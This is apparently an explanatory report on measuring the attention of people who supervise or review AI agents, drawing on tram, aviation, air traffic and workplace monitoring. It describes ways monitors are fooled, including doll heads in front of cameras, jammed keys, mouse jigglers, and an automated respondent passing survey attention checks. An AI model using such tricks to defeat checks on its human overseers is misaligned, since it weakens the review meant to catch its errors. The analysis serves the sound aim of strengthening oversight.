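A tram accident in Croydon, south London, in November 2016 led to one of the better-documented uses of fatigue cameras. The tram entered a bend at 73 km/h, where the limit was 20 km/h, and overturned. Seven people died and 61 were injured, according to Rail Engineer's *Microsleep causes accidents*. RAIB's official report, *Overturning of a tram at Sandilands junction, Croydon*, concluded that the driver had probably lost awareness on a stretch where he had little to do, possibly because of a microsleep.

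In October 2017 London Trams installed Guardian, a system made by the Australian company Seeing Machines. It uses infrared light to track the driver's eyelids and head. If it detects fatigue or distraction, it sounds an alarm, vibrates the seat and alerts the operating company through a data centre in Arizona.

Stewart (2020), in *RAIB Report*, a letter from the UK's rail regulator, gives the operating company's figures.

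| | April 2018 to February 2019 | April 2019 to January 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of period | 11 months | 10 months |
| Fatigue events recorded by Guardian | 382 | 167 |
| Events per month | 35 | 17 |
| Guardian alarm | On | On |
| Drivers' schedules | Original | Redesigned using Guardian's data |

The monthly number of fatigue events fell by about half, but the alarm was on throughout, so the fall doesn't show how well the alarm works. The new schedules are a more likely explanation. The company had no comparison group, and it was trying to convince the regulator that it had done enough. It also reported a 52% fall in hazard braking caused by driver error, the biggest source of harm to its passengers. This is somewhat better evidence because the camera doesn't measure braking, but other safety measures could have contributed.

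In 2017 Fitzharris, Liu, Stephens and Lenné reported a study of an Australian truck fleet that separated the effect of warning drivers from that of also telling their employer. A camera system that tracked drivers' eyelids first recorded fatigue events without telling anyone, then warned drivers in the cab, and finally also alerted the company's management. Fatigue events fell by 66% with the warnings alone and by 95% when managers were alerted as well, so alerting managers removed about 85% of the events that remained.

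Lenné worked for Seeing Machines. The phases came one after another, so other changes at the company could have affected the results. The study also doesn't show whether managers helped tired drivers to rest or whether drivers feared the consequences.

The Croydon operator considered linking Guardian to the brakes, as railways do with alerters, but decided against it. Guardian lacked the safety rating needed to certify a braking system. It also couldn't always distinguish inattention from good driving, such as when a driver watched something beside the track for a long time. A false alarm is a minor annoyance, but needless hard braking in a city centre could injure passengers.

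At 13 high-risk places, London Trams therefore relies on a separate system that measures the tram's speed. If a tram passes a beacon too fast, the system applies the brakes whether or not the driver is awake. ORR, the rail regulator, later reported that every UK tram network had either installed equipment to control speed and detect vigilance or set a date for doing so.

### One pilot at the controls

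Aircraft manufacturers want to let one pilot fly alone during part of the cruise while the other sleeps. EASA, Europe's aviation safety regulator, requires this to be at least as safe as having two pilots at the controls. The aircraft would therefore need to detect if the lone pilot fell asleep or became ill. *The state of the art in assessing mental fatigue in the cockpit* adds that pilots flying alone may not notice their own performance declining.

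EASA commissioned Dutch and German research institutes to study the idea with EU funding. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) concluded in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* that equal safety cannot currently be demonstrated.

Rutten and colleagues used the other pilot as their standard for a monitoring system. In a simulation published in 1971, the other pilot took between 30 seconds and four minutes to notice that a colleague was subtly incapacitated, and 90 seconds on average. Rutten and colleagues found that cameras, eye trackers, heart monitors and brain sensors were not accurate enough to match this. A co-pilot can notice sweating, a change in skin colour or a strange command, and can ask what is wrong.

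The researchers ruled out EEG because they expected pilots to reject it as too invasive. They also doubted that eye tracking would work reliably in all lighting conditions or through sunglasses. Manufacturers had not shared details of the systems they were developing, so a better system may exist.

Simpler checks had problems too. In cruise, a pilot may have no reason to touch the controls for a long time, so the researchers considered asking the pilot to respond at regular intervals, as on trains. They warned that such a system would need careful design to avoid false alarms and interference with other tasks. Cabin crew could check on the pilot every 15 minutes, but they would detect some problems later than a co-pilot would and might miss subtle ones, especially if they always asked the same questions.

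In simulator tests, 80% of crews reported high fatigue when one pilot was alone at the controls, and several pilots thought they had microsleeps. But even a sensor that correctly reported whether the pilot was awake would not replace a colleague who checks decisions. During one simulated failure, the lone pilot made a mistake in choosing an airport to divert to, and corrected it only after the other pilot returned and they reviewed the decision together.

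EASA now wants alertness monitoring and other new cockpit technology proven on two-pilot flights first. According to Mexico Business News' *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* (2025), the agency originally planned to decide on smaller crews by 2027.

### EEG in mines and air traffic control

Some mining and trucking companies already use EEG. SmartCap's headband estimates how well the wearer can resist falling asleep, and warns them when this ability declines. In principle, it could give a warning before the driver's eyelids droop, which a camera could not. A mine would need to count driving errors or near misses to find out whether the headband makes driving safer, because its score can't be used to check its own accuracy.

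Di Flumeri, De Crescenzio and colleagues (2019), in *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation*, used EEG to decide how much work a computer should do for air traffic controllers. Fourteen professional controllers from Italy supervised simulated traffic at Munich airport. Software handled almost everything, and the controllers had to intervene only if aircraft came dangerously close to each other or an emergency occurred.

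Each controller completed two 45-minute scenarios in random order. In one, the automation stayed at its highest level. In the other, the software checked the controller's EEG vigilance score every five minutes. If the score was mostly low, the software handed some tasks back to the controller, such as giving aircraft instructions about speed and altitude. The controller also received questions about the traffic, and the software highlighted aircraft that, according to an eye tracker, the controller had not looked at for a while. When the score recovered, the automation returned to its highest level.

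| Measure | Automation always high | Automation adjusted by EEG |
|---|---|---|
| Average vigilance score (0 = low, 1 = high) | 0.42 | 0.51 |
| Share of time classed as low vigilance | 60% | 39% |
| Fall in score between the first and last five minutes | 49.9% | 21.4% |
| Eye fixations per second | 4.6 | 4.3 |
| Self-rated workload | 38 | 43 (difference not significant) |

The adjusted automation seems to have kept the score higher, but the score may not measure vigilance well. To calibrate it for each controller, the researchers recorded 15 minutes of supervision. They assumed that vigilance was high in the first five minutes, when they asked two questions about the traffic, and low in the last five. The software may therefore have learned to recognise anything that changed over those 15 minutes. Giving instructions by mouse could also alter controllers' brain activity without helping them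 notice conflicts between aircraft.

The eye-tracking results offer limited support. Controllers looked at new aircraft slightly sooner when the automation adjusted to them, but the difference was barely statistically significant. They also made fewer fixations per second. The researchers had planned to treat more fixations as a sign of vigilance, but they interpreted the lower rate as a sign that controllers were processing what they saw more carefully. Either interpretation is possible, so this result is weak evidence. Questionnaires showed no significant difference in mind-wandering.

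Di Flumeri and colleagues did not measure whether controllers detected more conflicts. They thought performance could not be measured because the fully automated system required no actions from controllers. They might have been able to measure it by planting conflicts that the software left for controllers to find.

The experiment also lacked a group whose automation changed at random times, as the researchers acknowledge, so it's unclear whether EEG was necessary. Handing back some work every ten minutes might have been just as effective and much cheaper. The EU's air traffic research programme funded the study. Four of the ten authors were affiliated with BrainSigns, an Italian neurotechnology company, and had patented the machine-learning method behind the score.

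### What each signal is for

The industries use these signals for different purposes.

| Setting | What the system checks | What happens when it finds a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear control room | Working hours and colleagues' observations | Rest or a fatigue assessment |
| Train | Regular responses from the driver | A warning, then automatic braking |
| Croydon tram | Eyelids and head movements | An alarm, a seat vibration and a report to the company |
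| Mining truck with SmartCap | EEG | A warning |
| Aircraft with one pilot at the controls (proposed) | Signs of sleep or illness | The system wakes the other pilot and keeps the aircraft stable |
| Air traffic control (experiment) | EEG | The controller gets more to do |

No employer or regulator in these cases treats a physiological reading as proof that someone monitored well. The UK rail regulator came closest when it accepted Guardian's data as part of the evidence that the tram company had reduced the risk of inattention, but it was judging a set of safety measures that included automatic speed control, not certifying that any driver had paid attention. West German railways did treat a foot movement, not a physiological reading, as a guarantee of fitness, but Peter and colleagues showed that a person could make that movement in light sleep.

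Approving a permission prompt in AI review is much like pressing the SIFA pedal. A supervisor who does it every minute or so is making a simple, well-practised response, and may do it without thinking. An "Are you still there?" button would probably create another reflex. The NTSB's suggestion of an alerter that requires thought is more promising. A planted error could do this, because the supervisor has to understand the request to refuse it. It would also interrupt the work less than a puzzle, since it looks like an ordinary item.

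The Hoxie collision is a warning about relying on activity logs. Review software might record an opened file or a test run as evidence that the reviewer was active, even though an AI assistant opened the file or ran the test. The log should therefore distinguish a person's actions from the software's, including anything that runs automatically after a single click.

Alertness alarms, like those in cars, are most relevant to people who supervise AI agents live, especially on long night shifts. A labeler who compares answers during the day is more likely to skim than to nod off.

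Employers could still learn from how the Croydon company used its data. If drowsiness alerts among agent supervisors cluster at the end of long shifts, employers can shorten those shifts without deciding whether each alert was right. They could also copy the tram network's speed control by automatically blocking the most dangerous commands, so that a sleeping supervisor can't approve them. The lone pilot's choice of airport suggests adding a second reviewer for decisions that software can't judge, since that reviewer can catch a mistake made by someone fully awake.

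## How an attention measure can be gamed

A reviewer whose pay depends on an attention score has a reason to game it, and so does an employer who has to convince customers or regulators that its oversight works. The West German train drivers who pressed the SIFA pedal out of habit were not trying to deceive anyone.

### Goodhart's law and a gaze bonus

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it to control something. Goodhart's law now usually means that a measure used as a target tends to stop tracking what people chose it to measure. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four forms of this failure: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

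Suppose an employer has 100 reviewers and pays a bonus to the ten with the highest gaze scores. The score is the share of working time that a reviewer's eyes point at the screen. Suppose also that reviewers catch 70% of faults on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and that the correlation between their gaze scores and the share of faults they catch is 0.5.

The regressional effect occurs even if nobody changes their behaviour. The gaze score partly reflects things unrelated to catching faults, such as how well the tracker works with someone's glasses, so some of the top scorers were just lucky. The ten top scorers would catch about 79% of faults on average, compared with about 88% for the ten reviewers who are best at catching them. The essay *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the original law doesn't seem to be about this effect, but an employer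 with an imperfect measure still can't avoid it.

Extremal effects appear when scores move outside the range in which the employer first studied them. Perhaps, among people who looked at the screen 60% to 90% of the time, those who looked more made more catches. To win the bonus, someone may now need 98%, which leaves little time to look away and think, take notes or ask a colleague. At that level, people with higher scores could make fewer catches. Manheim and Garrabrant give the similar example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for.

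In the causal variant, the employer raises the attention score without changing what made high scorers catch more faults. For example, reviewers who find the work interesting may both look at the screen more and catch more faults. A border that flashes whenever they look away would raise their scores without making the work more interesting. Something like this happened in the early simulation of Scantracker, the gaze tool later used at Quebec City Airport. The tool changed how people searched the screens but didn't help them catch more incidents.

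In the adversarial variant, people pursue their own goals. A reviewer could watch a video in a corner of the screen or put a picture of a face in front of the webcam. Suppose five of the 100 reviewers do this, score 100% and catch only half of the faults. They take half of the ten bonuses, and the ten winners now catch about 65% of faults on average, compared with 69% for the whole team. Manheim and Garrabrant call such behaviour a "cobra effect" when the reward itself causes it. The name comes from a possibly untrue story about people in colonial India who bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones.

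In that last case, the bonus goes to worse reviewers than a lottery would pick. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which pushing a measure too far is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. The paper proves that which form applies depends on how common very large gaps between the measure and the goal are. A fake face produces a very large gap, because the score is perfect and nobody is watching.

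### Doll heads and sunglasses

Drivers of partly automated cars have been fooling attention monitors for years. In June 2018 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, ordered a company to stop selling the Autopilot Buddy, a steering-wheel device marketed for "nag reduction" in Teslas. The device kept the car from warning drivers who had taken their hands off the wheel.

Drivers can also fool cameras that monitor their attention. According to Electrek's *Tesla's self-driving safeguards fooled by $30 doll heads* (2026), Chinese online shops sell small plastic heads for $20 to $50 as "travel companions" or "dashboard decorations". Drivers mount them near the mirror, where the cabin camera registers them as an attentive driver. InsideEVs' *Tesla Owners Are Using Doll Heads To Fool Full Self-Driving* describes them as the size of a ping-pong ball. *Tesla owners are now filming themselves breaking the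 law on FSD* (Lambert, 2026) describes videos of owners asleep or playing games while the car drives. One owner had hung a $20 bill over the camera.

A monitor can also fail because it can't read the driver's eyes. Hughes (2026), in *Tesla FSD Foiled By Sunglasses On Driver Asleep At The Wheel*, describes a driver who fell asleep on a Canadian mountain pass while wearing sunglasses. The driver may not have meant to fool the monitor. But the maker of any gaze monitor has to decide whether missing data count as attention, and a reviewer who learns which choice was made can exploit it.

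Better sensors make cheating harder. AAA, an American motoring organisation, tested camera-based and steering-wheel driver monitors on the road and found that people could deliberately fool both, but cameras were harder to fool. According to eDriving, a driver-safety company, steering-wheel sensors allowed up to 5.65 minutes of continuous distraction in ten-minute drives, and cameras allowed 2.25 minutes.

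### Learning the timing of reminders

People can also adapt to a monitor without using any device, as *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) shows. This study by the IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology recorded 3,858 attention reminders as 14 new Tesla drivers covered 12,161 miles with Autopilot on. The reminders began with a message and a flashing light. If the driver did not respond, the car added sounds, then slowed down and switched Autopilot off for the rest of the trip.

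| | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| First-stage reminders per 1,000 miles | 262 | 331 |
| Escalated reminders per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Lockouts (total) | 9 | 1 |
| Reminders that began with a hand on the wheel | 80% | 43% |
| Time from reminder to hand on wheel | 2.8 seconds | 2.8 seconds |

Drivers learned how long they could ignore the road before the consequences became unpleasant. Between the first and last weeks, the share of time with no hands on the wheel in the seconds around first-stage reminders rose by 33 percentage points, and glances away from the road rose by 9 points. Drivers also took their hands off the wheel again about a second sooner after a reminder ended. In 3% of cases, they silenced the reminder by nudging the wheel with a knee or another part of the body.

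An employer who counted only escalated reminders would conclude that attention had improved by almost two-thirds. This would be partly right, because very long periods of inattention did become rarer, and Mueller and colleagues think the lockouts deterred misuse. But 12 of the 16 lockouts involved one driver. The researchers also analysed behaviour only around the reminders, so they don't know how attentive people were over whole trips, and they had no usable gaze data for about a third of the reminders, partly because of darkness and sunglasses.

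Reviewers could adapt in the same way. If a tool warned them after 30 seconds of looking away, they might learn to glance back after 25. Mueller and colleagues suggest that earlier reminders and faster escalation might prevent this, but they say the idea needs testing.

### Faked typing

Office software that treats keystrokes or mouse movements as work is even easier to fool. In 2024 Wells Fargo dismissed more than a dozen people for simulating keyboard activity, according to Bloomberg Law's *Wells Fires Over a Dozen for 'Simulation of Keyboard Activity'* (2024). Banking Dive reported at the time that mouse jigglers, devices and programs that keep a computer awake by imitating its user, cost between $4 and $40 on Amazon.

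British police forces have investigated many similar cases. More than 50 officers and staff reportedly lost their jobs over "keyboard jamming" in three years, according to HR Grapevine's *'Keyboard jamming'* (2026), and Greater Manchester Police put 26 people under investigation in one operation in 2025. HR Grapevine's *Ex-detective caught faking work by 'key jamming' while WFH* (2025) describes a Durham detective who held down a key 38 times over 12 days. He pretended to work for 45 of the 85 hours he was logged in.

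Investigators can detect a jammed key because it produces an unusual keystroke record. Avon and Somerset Police's *Sgt X dismissed without notice after gross misconduct ruling* (2026) describes a sergeant who weighed down her keys with the corner of a picture frame. Her keystroke count was three to eight times that of colleagues in similar roles. Someone who imitated a normal typing rhythm would be harder to catch, so the known cases may mostly involve crude methods.

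The sergeant said she had done it to keep her laptop awake while she monitored calls on another screen. If so, she was faking keyboard activity while doing other work, and the keystroke count didn't measure how much attention she paid to the calls.

### Tests of exam software and survey checks

Universities face a similar problem when students take exams at home. Proctoring software records students and flags behaviour that suggests cheating. Bergmans, Bouali and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Online Proctoring using Proctorio*, tested one such product on 30 computer science students at the University of Twente in the Netherlands. They told six to cheat, five to act nervously and 19 to behave normally. The cheaters mostly used audio calls or virtual desktops, which run a second computer system inside the first.

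Proctorio flagged none of the six cheaters. Staff who checked the recordings, guided by the software's results, caught one cheater and wrongly suspected one honest student. The researchers then tried to design settings that would expose each known cheater, but three still did not stand out. With only six cheaters, all technically skilled, the result is compatible with a true detection rate of up to 39%, but it still gives little reason to trust a report with no flags.

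The staff also found it "very boring" to watch whole recordings, and all of them switched to clicking on the moments the software had highlighted. People hired to watch videos of reviewers would probably have the same trouble paying attention.

Online surveys use attention checks, such as an instruction to choose a particular answer, to screen out people who aren't reading. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes an automated respondent that passed 99.8% of 6,000 such trials, which included logic puzzles and questions meant to expose machines. A correct answer therefore no longer proves that a person was paying attention, or even that a person gave the answer.

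This shows what is possible but not how often it happens. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports on a later study of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, in which fewer than 1% contained text that probably did not come from a human. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, the share was around 16% of 400 responses. The flagged answers were poor, which suggests they came from old-fashioned scripts rather than modern chatbots, which did better than people on nearly all the study's measures.

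The survey company Prolific funded the study and employs two of its authors, and Westwood objects that outsiders can't test its detection tool. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), some of whom also have ties to Prolific, argue that Westwood overstates the danger and confuses several different risks.

Crowd workers can also use a chatbot to do the labeling. Natalia Pinzón, who studies the integrity of survey data, told Retraction Watch that people sometimes use language models to give fraudulent answers. A labeler could look at each item for a normal length of time and then copy the chatbot's choice. The gaze data would be genuine, and the labeler might even catch the planted errors, but the developer would get the chatbot's judgement instead of the human one it paid for.

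### Employers' incentives

An employer that has to prove its reviewers pay attention usually also decides how to calculate the score. Suppose a tracker finds that a reviewer looked at the screen for 300 minutes of an eight-hour shift and away for 100, half of that in glances shorter than ten seconds, with no usable data for the other 80. The employer could report that the reviewer was attentive for 62.5% of the shift. It could raise the score to 75% by excluding the missing data, and to 87.5% by also counting the short glances as attention.

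| Rule for the score | Result |
|---|---|
| Count missing data as inattention | 63% |
| Ignore missing data | 75% |
| Count missing data as attention | 79% |
| Ignore missing data and count short glances away as attention | 88% |
| Count both missing data and short glances away as attention | 90% |

If a customer demands an attention score of 80%, the employer can meet the requirement without changing the review, by changing the rules for scoring time when the reviewer looks away or the tracker loses their eyes. Each rule is defensible, since people do look away to think and trackers do lose the eyes of attentive people. Manheim and Garrabrant describe an extreme version, in which a teacher raises students' grades without teaching them more.

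Tesla has relaxed its demands on drivers' attention. In December 2025, Electrek reported that when chief executive Elon Musk was asked whether the latest version of Tesla's driver assistance allowed texting at the wheel, he replied, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes." Fortune (2025) pointed out that texting while driving is illegal in nearly every US state and that the Model Y manual tells drivers not to use their phones with Autopilot on. Tesla can make its cars more convenient by loosening the threshold for what counts as attentive, and an employer of reviewers could do the same to get a better score or fewer interruptions.

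A company can also choose which figure to publish. Senator Markey's office (2026) accused Tesla of promoting its driver assistance with misleading and incomplete safety statistics. An AI developer could announce that its reviewers were attentive 95% of the time and leave out that they caught only 40% of planted errors. An employer can also raise the catch rate by planting easy errors. Customers would be better protected if an outside auditor chose the errors and set the scoring rules before seeing any data.

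### Which signals are hardest to fake

A reviewer can fake a signal, for example by putting a doll in front of the camera, or produce a real one without judging the content. Someone who moves their eyes over every line while planning a holiday produces real gaze data, so a better camera would not reveal that they aren't judging what they read.

| Signal | Ways to fake it | Genuine signal without judgement |
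|---|---|---|
| Typing and mouse movement | A weight on a key, a mouse jiggler | Aimless scrolling |
| Gaze | A doll's head, a picture of a face | Eyes on the text, mind elsewhere |
| Pupil size | A change in screen brightness | Effort spent on another problem |
| EEG | A replayed recording, another wearer | Concentration on something else |
| Response to planted errors | A shared list of known errors, a chatbot | Hard to produce, except by objecting to everything |

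The documented cases above involve typing and gaze. The entries for pupils and EEG are possibilities inferred from how those signals work. EEG is probably the hardest physical signal to imitate, since a weight or a doll has no brain activity. But an employer would still need to know who was wearing the headset and whether someone had altered the data. A person could also raise a crude engagement index without any electronics by clenching their jaw, as in the earlier example.

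A test that uses planted errors is the hardest to pass without judging the content, because the right response depends on that content. Counting false alarms would expose anyone who objected to everything.

### Ways to make cheating less worthwhile

An employer could keep alerts private so that reviewers have less to gain by fooling the sensor, but that may not be enough. Tesla owners buy doll heads to fool the sensor even though no employer sees their scores, because the reminders annoy them and can lead to a lockout. A reviewer who can switch off an alert has much less reason to fool the sensor. The Australian truck study suggests alarms can help even before managers receive reports, but it counted signs of fatigue, not attempts to cheat.

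Random audits check the attention score against how many planted harmful requests a supervisor catches. Suppose one supervisor checks an agent's requests and refuses 70% of the planted ones, while another approves almost everything and refuses 10%. Out of ten planted requests, the second has about a 99% chance of refusing three or fewer, and the first has about a 1% chance. An audit therefore needs far fewer planted requests to expose someone who has stopped checking altogether than to rank honest reviewers.

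The best evidence for this approach comes from airports, where Buser and colleagues checked screeners' scores on planted images against covert tests. Their result supports checking one measure of what screeners catch against another, but an employer using an attention score would have to run its own comparison. It would also have to repeat the comparison after tying pay to the score, because the measures may agree less closely once people have a reason to cheat.

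Combining signals should also make faking harder, because a trick that fools one sensor, such as a doll's head in front of a camera or a weight on a keyboard, won't necessarily fool the others. But the studies that combined EEG with eye tracking aimed to recognise mental states, not to catch people cheating. Proctorio combined video, sound and keystrokes but flagged none of six deliberate cheaters. A labeler who reads each item normally and then copies a chatbot's answer could likewise go undetected by every sensor.

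## What monitoring does to the people monitored

Many labelers already have monitoring software on their computers. Most of it records simple things such as mouse movement, but it affects their pay, which gives some idea of how employers might use brain or gaze recordings.

### Timers, screenshots and activity scores

Salomons (2026), in *digital boss*, describes doing gig work for an AI training website from late 2025. He had to install software that tracked his hours and scored his productivity. He didn't object to the time tracking, but the score counted mouse movement as work, and anyone below 65% risked losing access to tasks. He got into the habit of moving the mouse while he read. He also stopped taking tasks that involved reading or watching videos, because they would lower his score however well he did them.

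Activity logs tend to undercount reading, as *Beyond the Prompt* (2026), a study of ten developers using a coding agent, also notes. The newsletter Breaking Even This Week reports that one worker lost six hours' pay on a completed project because screenshots had not captured enough keyboard activity during a task that was mostly reading. Mercor, which hires contractors to train AI, also checks billed hours with random screenshots, according to aitrainer.work's *Mercor Time Tracking*, a guide for contractors. The newsletter and the guide are informal sources, so they don't show how often workers lose pay unfairly.

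For *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, the Alphabet workers' union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 American data workers in 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. They recruited people through social media and worker networks, which may have attracted those with complaints. The median worker earned $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week. Employers set an average time per task for 69% of respondents, and more than half of these respondents thought it was often too short to do the task accurately. Only 14% of respondents found the standards for staying in the job completely clear.

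One worker was given five paid minutes to check each YouTube video for rule violations, even if the video lasted three hours. Five minutes at normal speed covers less than 3% of a three-hour video, yet an attention sensor could give this worker a perfect score. Another worker had two hours to make a model misbehave and earned nothing if the attempt failed. Those terms would encourage a red-teamer to look for easy failures instead of important ones.

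*The New White-Collar Gig Economy* (Bloomberg Law, 2025) reports that some bankers, lawyers and doctors earn hundreds of dollars an hour for training AI, while AFP (2025) reports that the work generally pays just a few dollars. Ephantus Kanyugi, vice-president of a Kenyan labelers' association with 800 members, told AFP that labelers spent whole days looking at dead bodies and zooming in on wounds, without mental health support. In the American survey, 62% also said their employer provided none. A gaze tracker would record labelers as inattentive when they looked away from these images, although looking away may be how they cope with the job.

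### More stress, no better performance

Psychologists have studied electronic monitoring at work since the 1980s. *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) combined results from 70 groups of people.

| Outcome | Groups | Correlation with monitoring | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job satisfaction | 16 | −0.10 | −0.16 to −0.04 |
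| Stress | 34 | 0.11 | 0.05 to 0.17 |
| Performance | 32 | −0.01 | −0.06 to 0.03 |
| Loafing, rule-breaking and similar behaviour | 11 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.16 |

Monitoring has a small effect on stress. If stress follows a bell curve, a correlation of 0.11 means that about 59% of monitored workers are more stressed than the average unmonitored worker. The correlation between monitoring and performance was −0.01 for both the quantity and the quality of work.

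Ravid, White and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers*, reached similar conclusions. The final version of their analysis covered more than 23,000 people and found no link between monitoring and performance, according to Scientific American's *Bosses are using AI to spy on employees' productivity*. It also found that monitoring of any kind tended to increase stress. The two meta-analyses probably share many studies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent analyses would be.

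These averages hide large differences between workplaces. Siegel and colleagues' estimate of the spread implies that monitoring would be associated with lower stress in roughly a quarter of settings like those they studied. How employers use the data may explain part of the difference. When monitoring came with performance targets, its correlation with job satisfaction was −0.25, compared with −0.08 without targets. When the system gave workers feedback, the correlation with stress was 0.27, compared with −0.02 without feedback. These figures compare different studies, which may also have differed in other ways. Still, an attention score that reviewers can see and must keep above 80% would involve both feedback and a target.

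Ravid and colleagues found that workers had more positive attitudes when monitoring was transparent and less invasive. In *The Effects of Digital Surveillance and Managerial Clarity on Performance*, Kala and Lyons (2025) randomly assigned online workers to surveillance or no surveillance, and gave only some of them a reason based on their past performance. Surveillance had no significant effect on average, but workers produced less when nobody explained why it was there or why it had stopped. In what is probably the same experiment, described in Scientific American, the best workers' productivity fell by nearly 20% when they were allowed to turn off the software but not told why. It did not fall when they were told they had earned this by working well.

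Monitoring improves some people's work. *Conspicuous Monitoring and Remote Work* (Jensen, Lyons and colleagues, 2020) reports a field experiment in Kenya that made monitoring more visible to remote workers without changing their pay or the technology. The workers improved on parts of the job that did not directly earn them money. Careful checking often does not directly earn labelers money either, so this is one of the more relevant results in favour of monitoring. *Monitoring, Motivation, and Management* (Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues, 2002) found that some employees shirked when they were less likely to be caught, but many did not respond to changes in monitoring. The difference was related to how well employees thought their employer treated them.

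Most of this evidence is about monitoring behaviour, such as calls and computer use, rather than EEG or gaze. About half of the studies in Siegel and colleagues' analysis date from 2009 or earlier. The closest evidence on sensors comes from the short trials described earlier, in which airport camera operators and air traffic controllers reported no clear increase in workload. Their scores did not affect their pay. People who had to wear a headset every day to keep their jobs might react quite differently.

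### Why monitored people may break more rules

Thiel, Bonner and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring Employees Makes Them More Likely to Break Rules*, surveyed more than 100 American employees. Those under monitoring were more likely to take unapproved breaks, ignore instructions, steal equipment and work slowly on purpose. Because employers may simply monitor people more where they already have problems, the researchers then gave another 200 employees a series of tasks and told half of them that they were under electronic surveillance. Those who believed they were being watched were more likely to cheat when they had the chance.

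Thiel and colleagues think monitoring makes people feel less responsible for their conduct. Monitored participants were more likely to say that responsibility for their actions lay with the person in charge of the surveillance. They cheated less if the experimenter treated them respectfully and paid the reward they had been promised. The small correlation between monitoring and rule-breaking in Siegel and colleagues' meta-analysis is consistent with this explanation, although the analysis drew partly on earlier work by Thiel's group.

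The same thing could happen in AI review. A reviewer with a good attention score may feel that they have done what the employer asked, and that a missed fault is someone else's responsibility. The experiment did not test this, because it measured cheating rather than careless checking.

People can also follow a monitored rule in ways that make the work less safe. Scientific American cites a 2020 study in which electronically monitored truck drivers were less likely to exceed their daily driving limits but more likely to crash, possibly because they drove faster to finish in time. HCAMag's *Is it worth it?* describes research in which monitored workers often took shortcuts and cut their breaks, and had more fatigue and injuries. A reviewer who skipped breaks to improve an attention score would likely become less attentive.

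### Sensors that work worse for some people

Thick, coiled or braided hair can hold EEG electrodes away from the scalp, which weakens the signal and lets in more electrical noise. Black workers are therefore more likely to get a poor recording from equipment that wasn't designed for their hair. In-ear devices avoid this problem but have far fewer electrodes.

Glasses can reflect a tracker's infrared light and hide the pupil. Narrow eyes or drooping eyelids can look partly closed, so PERCLOS may be too high if the software uses an average eye as its baseline instead of the person's own fully open eye. Researchers can exclude people whose eyes are hard to track. The coding-agent experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, for example, admitted only people who could work without prescription glasses. An employer, however, would have to make the equipment work for everyone on the team.

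Neurological differences can also lead software to misinterpret a signal that the sensor recorded correctly. Some studies have found more theta activity relative to beta in people with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), though the finding is inconsistent. A person with this pattern would score low on NASA's engagement index even when concentrating. Some people with ADHD also fidget or look away to help themselves concentrate, and a gaze score would count looking away against them.

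To see how this could affect pay, suppose two equally attentive reviewers each lapse on 10% of outputs. The sensor catches 80% of each reviewer's lapses, but it wrongly flags 10% of the first reviewer's attentive work and 25% of the second's, perhaps because of the second's hair. The employer pays both $15 an hour but doesn't pay for flagged outputs.

| Per 1,000 outputs | First reviewer | Second reviewer |
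|---|---|---|
| Reviewed during a lapse | 100 | 100 |
| Flagged correctly | 80 | 80 |
| Flagged wrongly | 90 | 225 |
| Total flagged | 170 | 305 |
| Hourly pay after deductions | $12.45 | $10.43 |

The second reviewer loses another $2 an hour through no fault of their own. Even if they never lapsed, they would still get 250 flags, as many as someone with the first reviewer's false-alarm rate who lapsed on 21% of outputs. The employer might not notice, because if one reviewer in ten has the higher false-alarm rate, the team's average is 11.5%, which is close to 10%.

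The employer could make the sensor less sensitive for the second reviewer, but the sensor would then miss more of their real lapses. The employer would also have to know that the sensor works badly for this person. If the cause is a medical condition, the reviewer may have to reveal it to get the flags corrected. In AWU-CWA and TechEquity's survey, 34% of respondents said they had a disability, but only 3 of the 42 who answered a question about accommodations had an accommodation.

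### What else a recording may reveal

Muhl writes in *The challenge of wearable neurodevices for workplace monitoring* that raw EEG can contain signs of epilepsy, Alzheimer's disease or Parkinson's disease, and that the wearer can't control what it reveals. A consumer headset is a poor tool for diagnosis, but an employer who keeps the raw recordings could reanalyse them years later with better software, or combine them with other data to predict how someone will perform. Storing only a score every few minutes would reduce this risk, although a long record of low scores could still hint at an illness.

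Screenshots and video also record things unrelated to attention. One mother in the American survey worked at home while her daughter played and napped, so a camera pointed at her might record the child too.

Other companies may get hold of the data. *As workplace surveillance grows, experts say it's good to know the ways* (Bussewitz, 2026) reports that researchers at three American universities found that common monitoring programs had shared workers' names, email addresses and other data with hundreds of outside companies without clearly saying so. Mercor faced at least seven class-action lawsuits after a data breach in 2026, according to *Workers sue $10 billion AI startup for collecting and exposing personal data* (Bindley, 2026). The suits allege that the breach exposed recorded job interviews, facial biometric data and screenshots of contractors' computers. Workers can't change their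 face or a neurological condition after a leak, as they could a password.

Labeling companies may also want to keep recordings as training data for AI. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ points out that a shortage of such data gives employers a new incentive to collect data on how people work. A detailed record of how experts check AI output could help train a system that replaces them. Of the American workers surveyed, 36% already believed they were training AI to do their own jobs.

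### Consent when refusal costs work

If an employer asked reviewers to agree to EEG or eye tracking, some would have little choice, as the existing consent forms for disturbing content show. In the American survey, 70% of respondents said their employer had asked them to sign such a form. Most could opt out or move to another project, but 11% said they would lose their job if they refused. One worker who could opt out thought that doing so might leave them with no tasks.

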